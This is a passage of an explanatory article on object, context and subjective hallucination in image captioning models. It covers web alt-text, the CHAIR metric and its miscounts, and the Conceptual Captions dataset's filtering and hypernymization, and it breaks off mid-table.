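# Object and Context Hallucination in Image Captioning Models Trained on Web Data

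## Image captioning, web alt-text and three kinds of unsupported claim

An image captioning model takes in a picture and produces text describing it, such as "people playing frisbee". These models are mainly intended for describing images to people who cannot see them and for indexing images so that people can search for them. Captioning models also produce claims that the picture does not support, which makes them less useful for both purposes. Researchers call this hallucination, a term that covers several faults with little else in common.

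Since about 2018, most image captioning models have learned from text that programs collect from web pages. The people who wrote that text were often not trying to describe a picture. Because a captioning model learns by imitation, the text's original purpose matters a great deal.

### How a captioning model works

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes a design that later captioners have broadly kept. An image encoder, which in that paper was a network already trained to classify photographs, turns the picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. A text decoder then writes the caption one word at a time. At each step, it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the image and the words so far. Two special words mark the start and end of the caption, and the decoder stops when it produces the end marker.

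For an image $I$ and a caption with words $S_1, \dots, S_N$, where $S_0$ is the start marker and $S_N$ the end marker, the probability of the whole caption is the product of the probabilities at each step. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Training requires a large set of images with text attached. For each pair, the training program gives the decoder the image and the caption's words up to some point, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder assigns to the true next word. The sum of these values over the caption is the cross-entropy loss. A true word assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce this loss.

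The cross-entropy loss does not depend on whether a word names something visible. Suppose the text beside a photograph of a man in a suit reads "the new general manager of the team". The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards those words and away from "a person". The model cannot work out the man's job from his suit, but it can learn how often such text accompanies similar pictures, and the loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match those frequencies. If three in ten training photographs of men in suits came with text about managers, a captioner that has learned its data well will assign a probability of about 30% to a manager when given another such photograph.

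To caption a new image, the program has to turn these probabilities into one sentence. Choosing the most likely word at each step can go wrong, because a good first word can lead to a poor sentence. Beam search keeps several unfinished sentences, extends each with possible next words, keeps the best few, and repeats. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 at a time, and keeping only one lowered their score by 2 points on BLEU, a word-overlap measure from machine translation. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018), which used web text for training, kept 4. In both cases the output approximates the most probable caption. "Probable" here means likely as text of the sort in the training data, so a very probable caption can still be false of the picture.

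Later work changed the components more than the overall design. The 2014 decoder received the image once, before the first word, and kept it in memory. Sharma and colleagues also tried a Transformer, a kind of network that can refer back to the encoded image at every word. Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, commonly replace the decoder with a large language model and feed it the encoded image as if it were a sequence of extra words. They still write piece by piece, and training on image-text pairs still rewards them for predicting the accompanying text.

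### Paid describers and page authors

The best-known commissioned captions are those for COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs from Flickr. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gathered just over a million captions, at least five for each image. They instructed workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and leave out unimportant details. Workers could not give people proper names or describe what might have happened in the past or future, or what a person might say.

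Those prohibitions exclude most of what a photograph cannot show. They don't cover opinions, but workers asked to list the important parts of a scene have little reason to offer any. Chen and colleagues also gave a small probability model of how annotators choose words. It makes the simplifying assumption that annotators use a word only when the matching thing is in the image, which is a fair approximation for COCO.

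It is a bad approximation for alt-text, the text that a web page provides for readers who cannot see an image. Screen-reading software speaks it aloud to blind users. WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), which defines the HTML language, calls alt-text "a replacement for the image, not a description of the image". Replacing every image with its alt-text should not change the meaning of the page. For a photograph of an unhappy politician in a news story, WHATWG suggests "The President is sad." It requires the company's name for a logo at the head of a page and an empty string for a decorative image. An author who follows these rules will regularly write things that a stranger could not get from the picture alone, and this is right for a blind reader of that page.

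Other authors write alt-text for search engines. Google advises site owners to use keywords appropriately, fit alt-text to the content of the page and avoid keyword stuffing. In remarks included in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Describes Importance Of Page Image Is Embedded On For SEO* (2024), Google's John Mueller pointed out that a photograph of a beach might serve as a relaxing poster, or show a hotel's beach or the site of a chemical spill. A hotel should therefore name itself and the place in its alt-text instead of writing only "photo of a beach", whereas a COCO worker could only have guessed the hotel's name.

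Captions for news photographs follow another set of conventions. World Press Photo's *What is required in captions?*, the guidance for its 2026 contest, requires the who, what, where, when and why of every picture, including the city and the date. WHATWG forbids authors to put a caption of this kind in the alt-text, but many do. One of the raw alt-texts that Sharma and colleagues print gives a worker's nationality, the hotel whose debris the worker is clearing, the town and the day. Another describes an airliner landing, names the airline and the model, and ends with the words "Stock Image". A third reads, in full, "The meaning of life". Sharma and colleagues filtered such text heavily and replaced names with general classes before training on it, which removes some of the problem.

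Vinyals and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch. They used a million Flickr photographs with text written by the photographs' owners, and noted that there was no guarantee the text was visual or unbiased. They classed this as noise, which suggests random error, but much of the text is accurate and includes things the owners knew that were not in the picture.

### One photograph, four captions

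A photograph shows a man in a dark suit in front of a plain indoor wall, with both hands visible and empty. *Clue* (Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), which named two of the error types discussed here, gives three texts of the kind found in web data, any of which could accompany this photograph. The microphone in the table is an addition to the paper's examples.

| Caption | Kind of error | What would settle it |
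|---|---|---|
| "a person in a suit" | none | looking at the picture |
| "a person in a suit holding a microphone" | object hallucination | looking at the picture |
| "the new general manager of the team" | context hallucination | the club's records, and a date |
| "this is stylish" | subjective hallucination | nothing |

Object hallucination means naming a thing that is not in the image. Anyone with the photograph can catch it.

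Context hallucination means stating a fact that the image cannot support, such as who somebody is, where or when the picture was taken, or what happened before. A caption that calls a man the club's new general manager may be true, and on the club's own website it presumably was, because its author knew him. But a model trained on that page can wrongly apply the same words to a different man in a suit. Even for the right man, "new" stops being true after a few months, though the photograph hasn't changed.

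Subjective hallucination means stating an opinion that belongs to no identifiable judge. Alikhani and colleagues use their Subjective label mainly for phrases with no objective truth value, such as "pretty garden", which depend on the taste of an "implicit judge". On a shop's page, the judge is the shop, and readers discount its praise accordingly. When a captioning model produces "this is stylish", readers can't do the same because nobody holds the opinion.

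### Contradicted, unverifiable, or neither true nor false

These types sort claims by subject matter. Claims also differ in how they relate to the image. The image may contradict a claim or leave it open, or there may be no fact of the matter. Claims of the same type can relate to the image differently. For objects, the image contradicts a caption that puts a microphone in the man's empty hands, but leaves open whether he has a phone in his inside pocket. For context, the image leaves his job open, but the indoor wall contradicts a caption that places him on the pitch at the team's stadium.

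Text generation researchers drew a similar distinction before captioning researchers adopted it. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, distinguishing intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not in it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) applied both terms to captions with slightly different meanings. An intrinsic object hallucination is an object that is wrong or definitely not there, and an extrinsic one is an object whose existence nobody can verify from the image.

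"Stylish" fits neither category, because no additional evidence would make it true. Evaluators who have to classify opinions may treat them as a lesser fault. For example, the grading scale in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) rates fabricated content as major and a subjective interpretation that contradicts no fact as minor.

Recent annotation rules count an unverifiable claim as an error even if it happens to be true. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) counts a text as hallucinated if it is "more specific than it should be" for the image. By that rule, "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination when the beach could be any tropical beach, but "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. Mueller tells hotels to write something very close to the first example. *BalCapRL* (2026) similarly requires that a person be able to point either to the thing itself or to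 visible evidence that justifies the claim by ordinary world knowledge. A tall white hat and a kitchen justify "likely a chef", but two adults and a child do not by themselves justify "they are a family", and a suit does not justify "general manager".

This seems the right rule for a caption that must be supported by the image alone, but it is partly a convention about what viewers know. A supporter of the team might recognise the man's face as quickly as most people recognise the Eiffel Tower. "Ordinary" knowledge excludes what the supporter knows, so someone has to decide what counts as ordinary.

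### What the automatic scores reward

Having people check captions against images is slow and expensive, so for routine comparisons researchers instead score a caption by its similarity to one or more reference captions that already accompany the image. Three of these scores appear throughout the captioning literature.

METEOR gives higher scores to captions that use the same words as a reference in roughly the same order. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed it for machine translation. It matches words that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms, then computes precision $P$ (the share of the caption's words that are matched) and recall $R$ (the share of the reference's words that are matched). It combines them as $10PR/(R+9P)$, which puts most of the weight on recall, and lowers the result by up to half if the matches are scattered in short fragments. If there are several references,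 it uses the highest score.

CIDEr scores a caption higher when it shares phrases with the human-written references for the image, especially phrases that are rare across the dataset. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2015), in *CIDEr*, compare sequences of one to four words and weight each by its rarity. In a set of 10,000 images, a phrase that appears in the references of 10 images gets a rarity factor of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, while a phrase that appears in the references of 5,000 gets 0.69. The score is the caption's average similarity to the references. Vedantam and colleagues wanted to measure consensus and thought five references per image were too few, so they collected 50. An image from the web usually comes with one alt-text, so its CIDEr score measures similarity to what one page author wrote.

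SPICE rewards a caption for mentioning the same objects, attributes and relations as the reference captions, regardless of wording. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) designed it to keep shared phrasing from inflating the score. A metric that counts matching word sequences would rate a girl "standing on top of" a tennis court and a giraffe "standing on top of" a field as similar. SPICE instead breaks each caption into small propositions (there is a girl, the girl is young, the girl is on the court) and balances precision against recall over them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a human judge would check whether the image supports each proposition, but SPICE compares the propositions only with the references and doesn't use the image.

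METEOR and CIDEr also ignore the image. This does limited harm with COCO references, which mostly describe what anyone can see. But if the reference is "the new general manager of the team", the caption "a person in a suit" shares no words with it and gets a METEOR score of zero. The caption "The general manager of the team" matches six of the reference's seven words, in two fragments, and has no unmatched words of its own. It scores about 0.85 regardless of who the man in the photograph is.

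## Absent objects in captions learned from crowd-written data, to 2018

METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE all compare a caption with other captions, so they cannot show how often captioning models name things that are not in the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measured this directly for models trained on COCO, the kind that Sharma and colleagues compared with web-trained models in the same year. Annotators had outlined and labelled the objects in COCO's images as well as captioning them, so a program could check a caption against a list of what was there.

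### How CHAIR counts absent objects

Rohrbach and colleagues named their measure CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It covers the 80 object types labelled for COCO's segmentation challenge, such as person, bench, fork and dining table. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular, and looks each word up in a list of synonyms that maps "player" to "person", for example. It handles two-word names separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It ignores words not on the list.

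CHAIR counts an object as present if annotators outlined it or if any of the image's reference captions mentions it. Both sources have gaps. Annotators labelled dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "tables". Caption writers leave out many of the objects in a scene. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, the measured hallucination rates rose because CHAIR counted objects as absent when they were in the image.

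CHAIR comes in two versions, one per object mentioned ($i$, for instance) and one per caption ($s$, for sentence):

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose that a test set consists of just three images, and that a model gives them these captions, all of which appear in the paper:

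| Caption | Objects among the 80 | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" | broccoli, fork | fork |
| "A man standing on top of a sandy beach" | person | none |

The captions mention six objects, two of them absent, so CHAIR$_i$ is 2/6, or 33%. Two of the three captions contain an absent object, so CHAIR$_s$ is 67%. "Plate" and "beach" are not among the 80 types, so they do not affect either figure. CHAIR$_s$ counts a caption with one absent object the same as one with five.

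### Rates in the models of 2018

On COCO's standard test split, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an absent object, depending on the model. The models all generated captions with the same kind of recurrent network, which carries a memory from word to word, and differed mainly in how they fed the image into it. The table gives CHAIR$_s$ and CIDEr (multiplied by 100) for six of them. The second figure in each pair comes from a version of the model trained to maximise CIDEr.

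| Model | What the decoder receives | Captions with an absent object | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | a summary of the image at every word | 17.7% → 17.7% | 90.8 → 93.0 |
| FC | a summary of the image once, at the start | 15.4% → 14.4% | 95.8 → 103.9 |
| Att2In | a grid of image regions, reweighted at every word | 10.8% → 12.2% | 102.0 → 106.7 |
| TopDown | a grid of image regions, reweighted at every word | 8.4% → 13.6% | 107.6 → 117.2 |
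| TopDown-BB | regions that a detector proposes as likely objects | 8.3% → 10.4% | 113.7 → 120.6 |
| NBT (Neural Baby Talk) | objects that a detector has named | 7.4% | 105.1 |

Models with access to separate regions of the image named absent objects less often. Attention, which reweights those regions at every word, seems to have mattered less than access to the regions themselves. In a separate set of runs, Rohrbach and colleagues tested TopDown with components removed. The full model named an absent object in 10.8% of captions. Replacing attention with an average over the regions raised this to 14.2%, and removing the regions raised it to 25.7%. NBT's low rate is partly due to its detector, which was trained on COCO's own object labels.

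When a model is trained for CIDEr, it generates captions for training images, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring captions more probable. CIDEr scores rose for all five models trained this way, but the share of captions with an absent object also rose for three of them, by more than half for TopDown. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalise absent objects enough. If so, guessing can raise a model's average score, because adding "on a table" matches several word sequences when the references contain the phrase and lowers the score only slightly when they don't.

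Training the captioner against a second network, itself trained to distinguish the captioner's output from human captions, had the opposite effect. The rate of absent objects fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, but CIDEr also fell, from 100.4 to 79.3, so choosing between these models by CIDEr would have favored the one that named more absent objects.

Hallucination rates usually rose when the test images differed from the training images. In one test, the pairs of objects in the test captions never occurred together in the training captions. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and FC's from 15.4% to 21.3%. NBT's fell to 6.2%, but its detector had been trained on the test images, so the comparison is unfair. In another test, where the training data left out some types of object, TopDown's rate was 12.1%. The standard split therefore understates how often these models would hallucinate objects in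 photographs unlike COCO's.

### Guessing from the preceding words

The invented objects were mostly plausible. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of them, depending on the model. A dining table was the most common invented object for every model except the one trained against a second network. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before it, as in "a group of people sitting around a table" or "a pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". Similarly, "kitchen" often preceded an invented sink, and "laying" an invented bed. Models also tended to add a laptop to pictures of cats and a chair to pictures of dogs.

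This is expected of a decoder that predicts each word partly from the words before it. After "sitting on top of a", the word "table" is a good guess even without seeing the picture. Researchers call this knowledge of which words tend to follow others a language prior. A captioner needs one to write fluently, but if the image has too little influence, the prior determines the word instead.

Rohrbach and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing each model's errors with the output of two simpler models. A classifier estimated the probability $P(w \mid I)$ that each object was present, using only the image. Image consistency is the average of this probability over the objects in question. A language model trained on COCO text predicted each word from the preceding words, without the image. Language consistency is $1/R(w)$, where $R(w)$ is the word's rank among the language model's predictions.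 In the caption about broccoli and a fork, the language model ranked "fork" first for the last word, which gives a score of 1; a word ranked second would score 0.5. For the same image, the classifier gave the highest probabilities to bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table.

Among the five stripped-down versions of TopDown, those that invented more objects made errors closer to those of the text-only language model, while those that invented fewer made errors closer to those of the image classifier. FC's errors also shifted during training from resembling the language model's to resembling the classifier's, which suggests that it learned to write fluent captions before it learned to use the image.

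The evidence is good but not conclusive. It is a correlation across five versions of one design, and the two scores do not cleanly separate the causes. A classifier trained on COCO can also learn that forks often appear with plates, so a caption error that matches the classifier's output may still come from context.

Rohrbach and colleagues also noticed that hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, on average as the sixth word of nine, which suggested that earlier words had prompted them. They found further support by comparing the ordinary TopDown model's captions with those of a version that could not name absent objects. The words after a hallucinated object differed 47.3% of the time, and one hallucination could lead to another, such as a cat followed by a chair.

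Newer models also tend to mention invented objects late, but the cause may be simpler. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify invented objects from six vision-language models by position alone. Given one invented and one real object, the invented one came later about 80% of the time. But they point out that models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, last. When they asked a model to begin with the least obvious objects, the invented ones moved towards the start. Late position alone is therefore weak evidence for the language prior.

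In their other, more direct test, they gave the model its own caption again with a blank grey image in place of the picture, and checked whether it still predicted the invented object at the same point. If it did, the picture could not have been responsible for that prediction.

### Agreement with standard scores and human ratings

For the photograph of the woman on the phone, NBT's caption with the invented bench scored 87 on CIDEr. TopDown's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 54. The caption with the bench also scored higher on SPICE, while the correct one scored slightly higher on METEOR.

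To see how typical this was, Rohrbach and colleagues calculated the correlation between each caption's score and whether the caption was free of absent objects. For three models and three scores, the correlations ranged from 0.17 (METEOR on TopDown's captions) to 0.32 (SPICE on FC's), where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. SPICE, which compares objects and relations, had the highest correlation for every model, but even at 0.32 it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in whether captions were free of absent objects.

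They then asked whether CHAIR adds anything to these scores as a guide to what people prefer. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated captions from five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5, with three workers per image. Rohrbach and colleagues added the CHAIR result to each standard score and measured the agreement with these ratings:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings | With CHAIR$_s$ added | With CHAIR$_i$ added |
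|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.281 |

The gain is small but appears in every case, which shows that people mind when a caption mentions absent objects and that the standard scores do not fully reflect this. The combined scores still agree only loosely with the ratings, so they miss much of what people liked or disliked in a caption.

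### Errors in the count itself

CHAIR is still widely used. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, made it their main test for long captions, and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) keeps CHAIR's original vocabulary, synonym list and combination of labels with reference captions.

CHAIR results depend heavily on caption length. Li and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, names an absent object in 55.4% of its captions. That rate is much higher than any from 2018, but the captions are also far longer. When they limited the model's captions to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), the rate was 22.4%, and at 128 tokens it was 49.4%. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no clear link between length and absent objects, but they were comparing models whose captions averaged nine words. Alongside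 CHAIR, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* sensibly reports caption length and a score that accounts for how many real objects the captions mention.

CHAIR also does not account for how a caption uses a word. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon, and CHAIR counts the people as absent objects. It would do the same with a cat that appears only in the writing on a shirt. Chen and colleagues dropped the word "orange" from their main analysis because CHAIR kept counting the colour as the fruit. The metric detects no error, however, if a caption describes two people and the image shows only one.

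*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) contains the best test of how much this matters. Wang and Lai examined all 440 absent objects that CHAIR had counted in captions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for 500 COCO images. Qwen3-VL-8B is a newer open model whose captions average more than 300 words. Simple rules identified 127 of the objects as misread words. For the other 313, they had Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger AI model, inspect the image in two separate passes without access to COCO's labels.

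| What CHAIR had counted as an absent object | Cases |
|---|---|
| "orange" used as a colour | 80 |
| a verb form, such as "seated" (counted as a chair) or "tied" (a necktie) | 44 |
| a negated object, or another misreading | 3 |
| a noun with another meaning, such as "vessel sink" (a boat) | 114 |
| an object that was in the image | 33 |
| a borderline case between two types of object | 41 |
| unclear, or judged differently in the two passes | 67 |
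| an object judged absent in both passes | 58 |

According to CHAIR, 57.8% of the captions contained an absent object, while the judge confirmed one in 10.8%. The judge's standard was strict, since both passes had to agree, and it covered only the 80 object types. Still, most of what CHAIR counted for this model was not hallucination. Wang and Lai also tested a method that stops the model from writing objects it has low confidence in when asked about them separately. With the method at its strictest setting, the judge confirmed no absent objects in any of the 500 captions, but the CHAIR figure was still 24.4%.

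The problem is much smaller for some models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same rules removed only 9 of 431 cases, although Wang and Lai did not have the judge check the rest. CHAIR can therefore make one model look worse than another only because it describes more colours. The 2018 figures are probably more reliable, because those models wrote short captions in COCO's style and had fewer chances to use a listed word in another sense.

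COCO's labels also contain errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked them, and its corrected labels include 51.5% more people and 61.5% more chairs. Many of the missing people were in crowds that annotators had outlined as a single group. Missing labels affect CHAIR less than these percentages suggest, because it counts "person" as correct if even one person in the image is labelled. Labels for objects that are not in the image make CHAIR count hallucinated objects as correct. *RePOPE* (2025) found that these false labels were more common than missing ones in POPE, a test that asks models yes-or-no questions about objects in COCO images. Correcting POPE's labels substantially changed the ranking of the models.

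*OVFact* (2025) points out that a captioner can also improve its CHAIR score by naming no objects, or only objects outside the 80 types. Wang and Lai found a similar problem with AMBER, another benchmark with a fixed list. When they checked the model's output only for listed objects, confirmed hallucinations of those objects fell from 159 to 0 across 500 images, while hallucinations of unlisted objects rose from 153 to 210. The model had replaced some of the blocked words with unlisted ones. Later measures such as ALOHa do not use a fixed list.

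CHAIR is designed to check only objects, so it also misses other unsupported details. The caption "a beautiful woman in Boston hears bad news on her cell phone" mentions a person and a phone. If both are in the photograph, CHAIR counts no hallucination, although the image may not support the city or the bad news, and "beautiful" is an opinion.

### Inferences by the people who wrote the captions

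A measure that covers only objects is not enough, because captioners trained on crowd-written text learned from descriptions that went beyond what was visible. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) had already shown that crowd workers write such descriptions. Flickr30K contains over 30,000 photographs, each with five crowd-written captions. Its creators had assumed that people who received only the photograph, with no information about its source, would describe only what it showed.

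Four of the five reference captions for one photograph add context that the image does not establish. The photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other, and the first caption describes roughly that. In the second, a boss is scolding a worker. In the third, a manager is discussing job performance with an employee. In the fourth, a boss is criticising a "hot, blond girl", which also adds an opinion about the woman's looks. The fifth describes the pair as "Sonic employees talking about work".

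Van Miltenburg calls such claims unwarranted inferences and found them in six areas:

- **Activity:** the lecture or the performance review in the captions above.
- **Ethnicity:** dark-skinned people described as African-American whether or not the photograph was taken in the United States.
- **Event:** people sitting in a gym who are said to be watching a game.
- **Goal:** a man who fastens his climbing harness "in order to have some fun".
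- **Relation:** older people near children described as their parents.
- **Status or occupation:** a man in a workshop described as a graphics designer.

These examples come from browsing part of the dataset, so they show that such inferences occur but not how common they are. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) also reports them throughout Dutch and German captions. For one photograph, workers writing in English, Dutch and German all suggested that a woman was a grandmother. COCO's instructions were stricter about some things but did not forbid guessing a job or a family tie.

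Collecting several captions per image reduces the effect of one worker's unusual guess, but not of a guess that many workers share. In the photograph of the man and woman, two of the five captions use the word "boss", and only for the man. A model that also writes "boss" gets a higher CIDEr score, and CHAIR does not count the word as a hallucination because it refers to a person who is in the picture.

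## Conceptual Captions and the claim that web data reduces hallucination, 2018

The captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues measured had all learned from COCO, which has about 120,000 photographs. In July 2018, two months before their paper appeared, Sharma and colleagues at Google published Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images with captions made from alt-text. They reported that captioners trained on it avoided object hallucination and described unfamiliar photographs better than COCO-trained ones. The evidence for better captions is fairly good, but the evidence on hallucination is thin. The dataset's captions also still contain many claims that a picture cannot support.

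### From five billion images to 3.3 million captions

A program collected over 5 billion images from about a billion English web pages, then put each image and its alt-text through five stages:

| Stage | What the program discards | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters | files other than JPEGs, small or very elongated images, pornography | under 35% |
| Text filters | alt-text that does not look like a sentence about a picture | about 3% |
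| Image-text filter | alt-text that shares no word with the image's predicted labels | about 40% |
| Text transformation | captions that become too short or inconsistent once names are gone | about 80% |
| Frequency filter | captions that mention a type of thing found 100 times or fewer | about 55% |

These percentages are approximate. The first three multiply to 0.4%, but Sharma and colleagues report that 0.2% of candidates, or about 10 million, survived those stages. The last two stages reduced these to 3.3 million pairs for training and about 50,000 for validation and testing. Roughly one in 1,500 original images remained.

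The text filters mostly check form. An alt-text must start with a capital letter and contain a noun, a preposition and a determiner (such as "the" or "a"). "Ferrari dice" fails because it has no preposition or determiner. The text must not contain much repetition or words that are very rare in the English Wikipedia. The program also discards text with a very positive or very negative sentiment score and crops stock phrases such as "click to enlarge picture".

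"The meaning of life" satisfies the rules of form, so it reaches the image-text filter, the only stage that compares the words with the picture. An image classifier with around 100,000 possible labels assigns 5 to 20 of them to the image, and the program looks for any of these labels in the alt-text. "The meaning of life" contains none of them and fails, but a single match is enough to pass, and the filter does not check the remaining words. If the alt-text for a photograph of a dog includes the word "dog", it passes even if it also includes the owner's name, the town and the date.

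### Replacing names with general classes

Most of the alt-texts that passed these filters contained the names of people or places. To test the effect of leaving the names in, Sharma and colleagues trained a captioner on the filtered text without further changes. In the example they print, the model captioned a photograph of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes performing at the Sydney Entertainment Centre as "Singer Justin Bieber performs onstage during the Billboard Music Awards at the MGM".

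The model correctly described the singer and the stage but got the man, the event and the venue wrong. Text about concert photographs tends to name a performer and an occasion, so the model named them too.

Google's web page for the dataset, *Creating Conceptual Captions*, gives two reasons for removing names. Some names are impossible to infer from the pixels. Others might be possible to infer, but training a model to identify individuals and write sentences at the same time would be extremely hard. The researchers suggested leaving names and places to a separate system that could use other information, such as the image's GPS data.

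Their solution was hypernymization, which replaces a name with its general class. One alt-text began "Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart attend the premiere of 'Hollywood Homicide'" and went on to name a film festival, a date in September 2003 and the town of Deauville in France. It has the required parts of speech, and a label such as "premiere" would have been enough to get it through the image-text filter. The program then transformed it:

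1. It deleted the date, the town and the title of the film, and reduced the festival's name to "festival".
2. It looked up both people in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and replaced each name with the class listed there, "actor".
3. It merged "actor and actor" into "actors".

The final caption is "actors attend the premiere at festival". The frequency filter kept it because its classes are common in the dataset, which has about 16,000 classes in total.

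Hypernymization makes web text look more like crowd-written captions, though this does not guarantee similar content. *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023) applied it to captions from Wikipedia and the *New York Times* and found that they became shorter, used fewer distinct words, and had word frequencies closer to COCO's.

### What hypernymization leaves behind

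Hypernymization removed the names, the film, the town and the date from the Deauville caption, but it kept two claims that the picture may not support, that the people are actors and that the event is a premiere. Nobody can tell from a photograph that two strangers in evening dress are actors. Formal clothes and a red carpet might suggest a premiere, but they would fit an awards ceremony or a charity gala equally well.

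The claim that Ford and Flockhart are actors was not in the original alt-text; the program added their occupation from the database. Similarly, it changed an alt-text that called Priyanka Chopra a former Miss World to "actor on the red carpet". In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) built a larger dataset without this step and found fewer uses of "actor", "artist" and "player".

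A captioner trained on such text can learn to write "actor" whenever it sees a person on a red carpet, and it will often be right because many people on red carpets are actors. Replacing names with classes therefore makes the model's guesses more likely to be true without giving it more evidence. It also makes mistakes harder to notice. Anyone who knows either singer can see that the caption about Justin Bieber is wrong. If the model had written "pop artist performs at awards", most readers would have accepted it, although the picture shows a rock singer at an ordinary concert.

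The transformation sometimes removes visible details while keeping invisible ones. An alt-text about two sculptures in the trees outside an empty office building in Bristol became "sculptures by person adorn trees outside the derelict offices". The program deleted the number of sculptures, which a viewer could count, but kept the fact that someone made them and the claim that the building contained offices.

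Other captions are closer to ordinary description. For a photograph of Demi Lovato, the program produced "pop rock artist wearing a black gown and sandals at awards". The photograph shows the gown and sandals but not the musical genre or the occasion. This mixture is typical of the examples that Sharma and colleagues print, and the caption does not indicate which of its words a model could have learned from the picture.

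Some opinions and advertising also remain, despite the sentiment filter. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) describes the dataset's captions as highly variable in quality. One caption it quotes, "make a recipe that will please the whole family with this recipe!", says a family will like the dish, which a photograph can't show.

### The argument from correlated objects

Sharma and colleagues noticed that COCO-trained captioners often invented objects, and suggested that this was caused by correlations in COCO, such as "if there is a kid at a table, there is also cake". A model trained on images where the three nearly always appear together has little chance to learn which part of the image the word "cake" refers to, so it may write "cake" whenever an image shows a child at a table. Web images are more varied, so a model trained on them should be better able to tell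 the objects apart.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, and it fits what Rohrbach and colleagues found about the laptops that COCO-trained models added to captions of cat pictures. Sharma and colleagues presented it as a hypothesis, but in their conclusion they state more firmly that web-trained models avoid pitfalls "such as object hallucination". The direct evidence consists of captions for four pictures. Each cell below gives a recurrent network's caption, followed by a Transformer's.

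| Picture | Trained on COCO | Trained on Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| a group of graduates | "a group of men standing in front of a building"; "a group of men in uniform and ties are talking" | "graduates line up for the commencement ceremony"; "graduates line up to receive their diplomas" |
| a cathedral cloister | "a couple of people walking down a walkway"; "a narrow hallway with a clock and two doors" | "a view of the nave"; "the cloister of the cathedral" |
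| a child at a table | "a child sitting at a table with a cake on it"; "a woman cutting a birthday cake at a party" | "a child's drawing at a birthday party"; "learning about the arts and crafts" |
| a cartoon | "a close up of a stuffed animal on a table"; "a picture of a fish on the side of a car" | "a cartoon businessman thinking about something"; "a cartoon businessman asking for help" |

The COCO-trained models clearly did worse on these pictures, inventing a building, a clock, a cake and a fish, among other things. But the researchers chose the examples, and took the pictures of the graduates and the cartoon from Conceptual Captions itself. COCO contains no cartoons, so the cartoon comparison mainly shows that a model does badly on a kind of image missing from its training data.

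The picture of the child is the best test of the argument about cake, and the result is mixed. Neither web-trained model mentioned a cake, but one still wrote "birthday party". It seems to have learned much the same association as the COCO-trained models, and expressed it as an occasion instead of an object. Other captions from the web-trained models include claims about purpose, such as "to receive their diplomas". The academic gowns justify "graduates", which is an improvement on "men in uniform", but the reason they are queuing is a guess.

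### Higher ratings and lower CIDEr scores

The main experiment was larger and better controlled. Sharma and colleagues had the captioners describe 1,000 test photographs from Flickr30K, which neither group of models had trained on. Three professional raters labelled each caption GOOD or BAD using common sense, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the share of captions that received at least one, two or three GOOD labels, and the CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100, for the same photographs.

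| Model | Training data | One or more | Two or more | All three | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | COCO | 39.0% | 27.6% | 17.3% | 35.6 |
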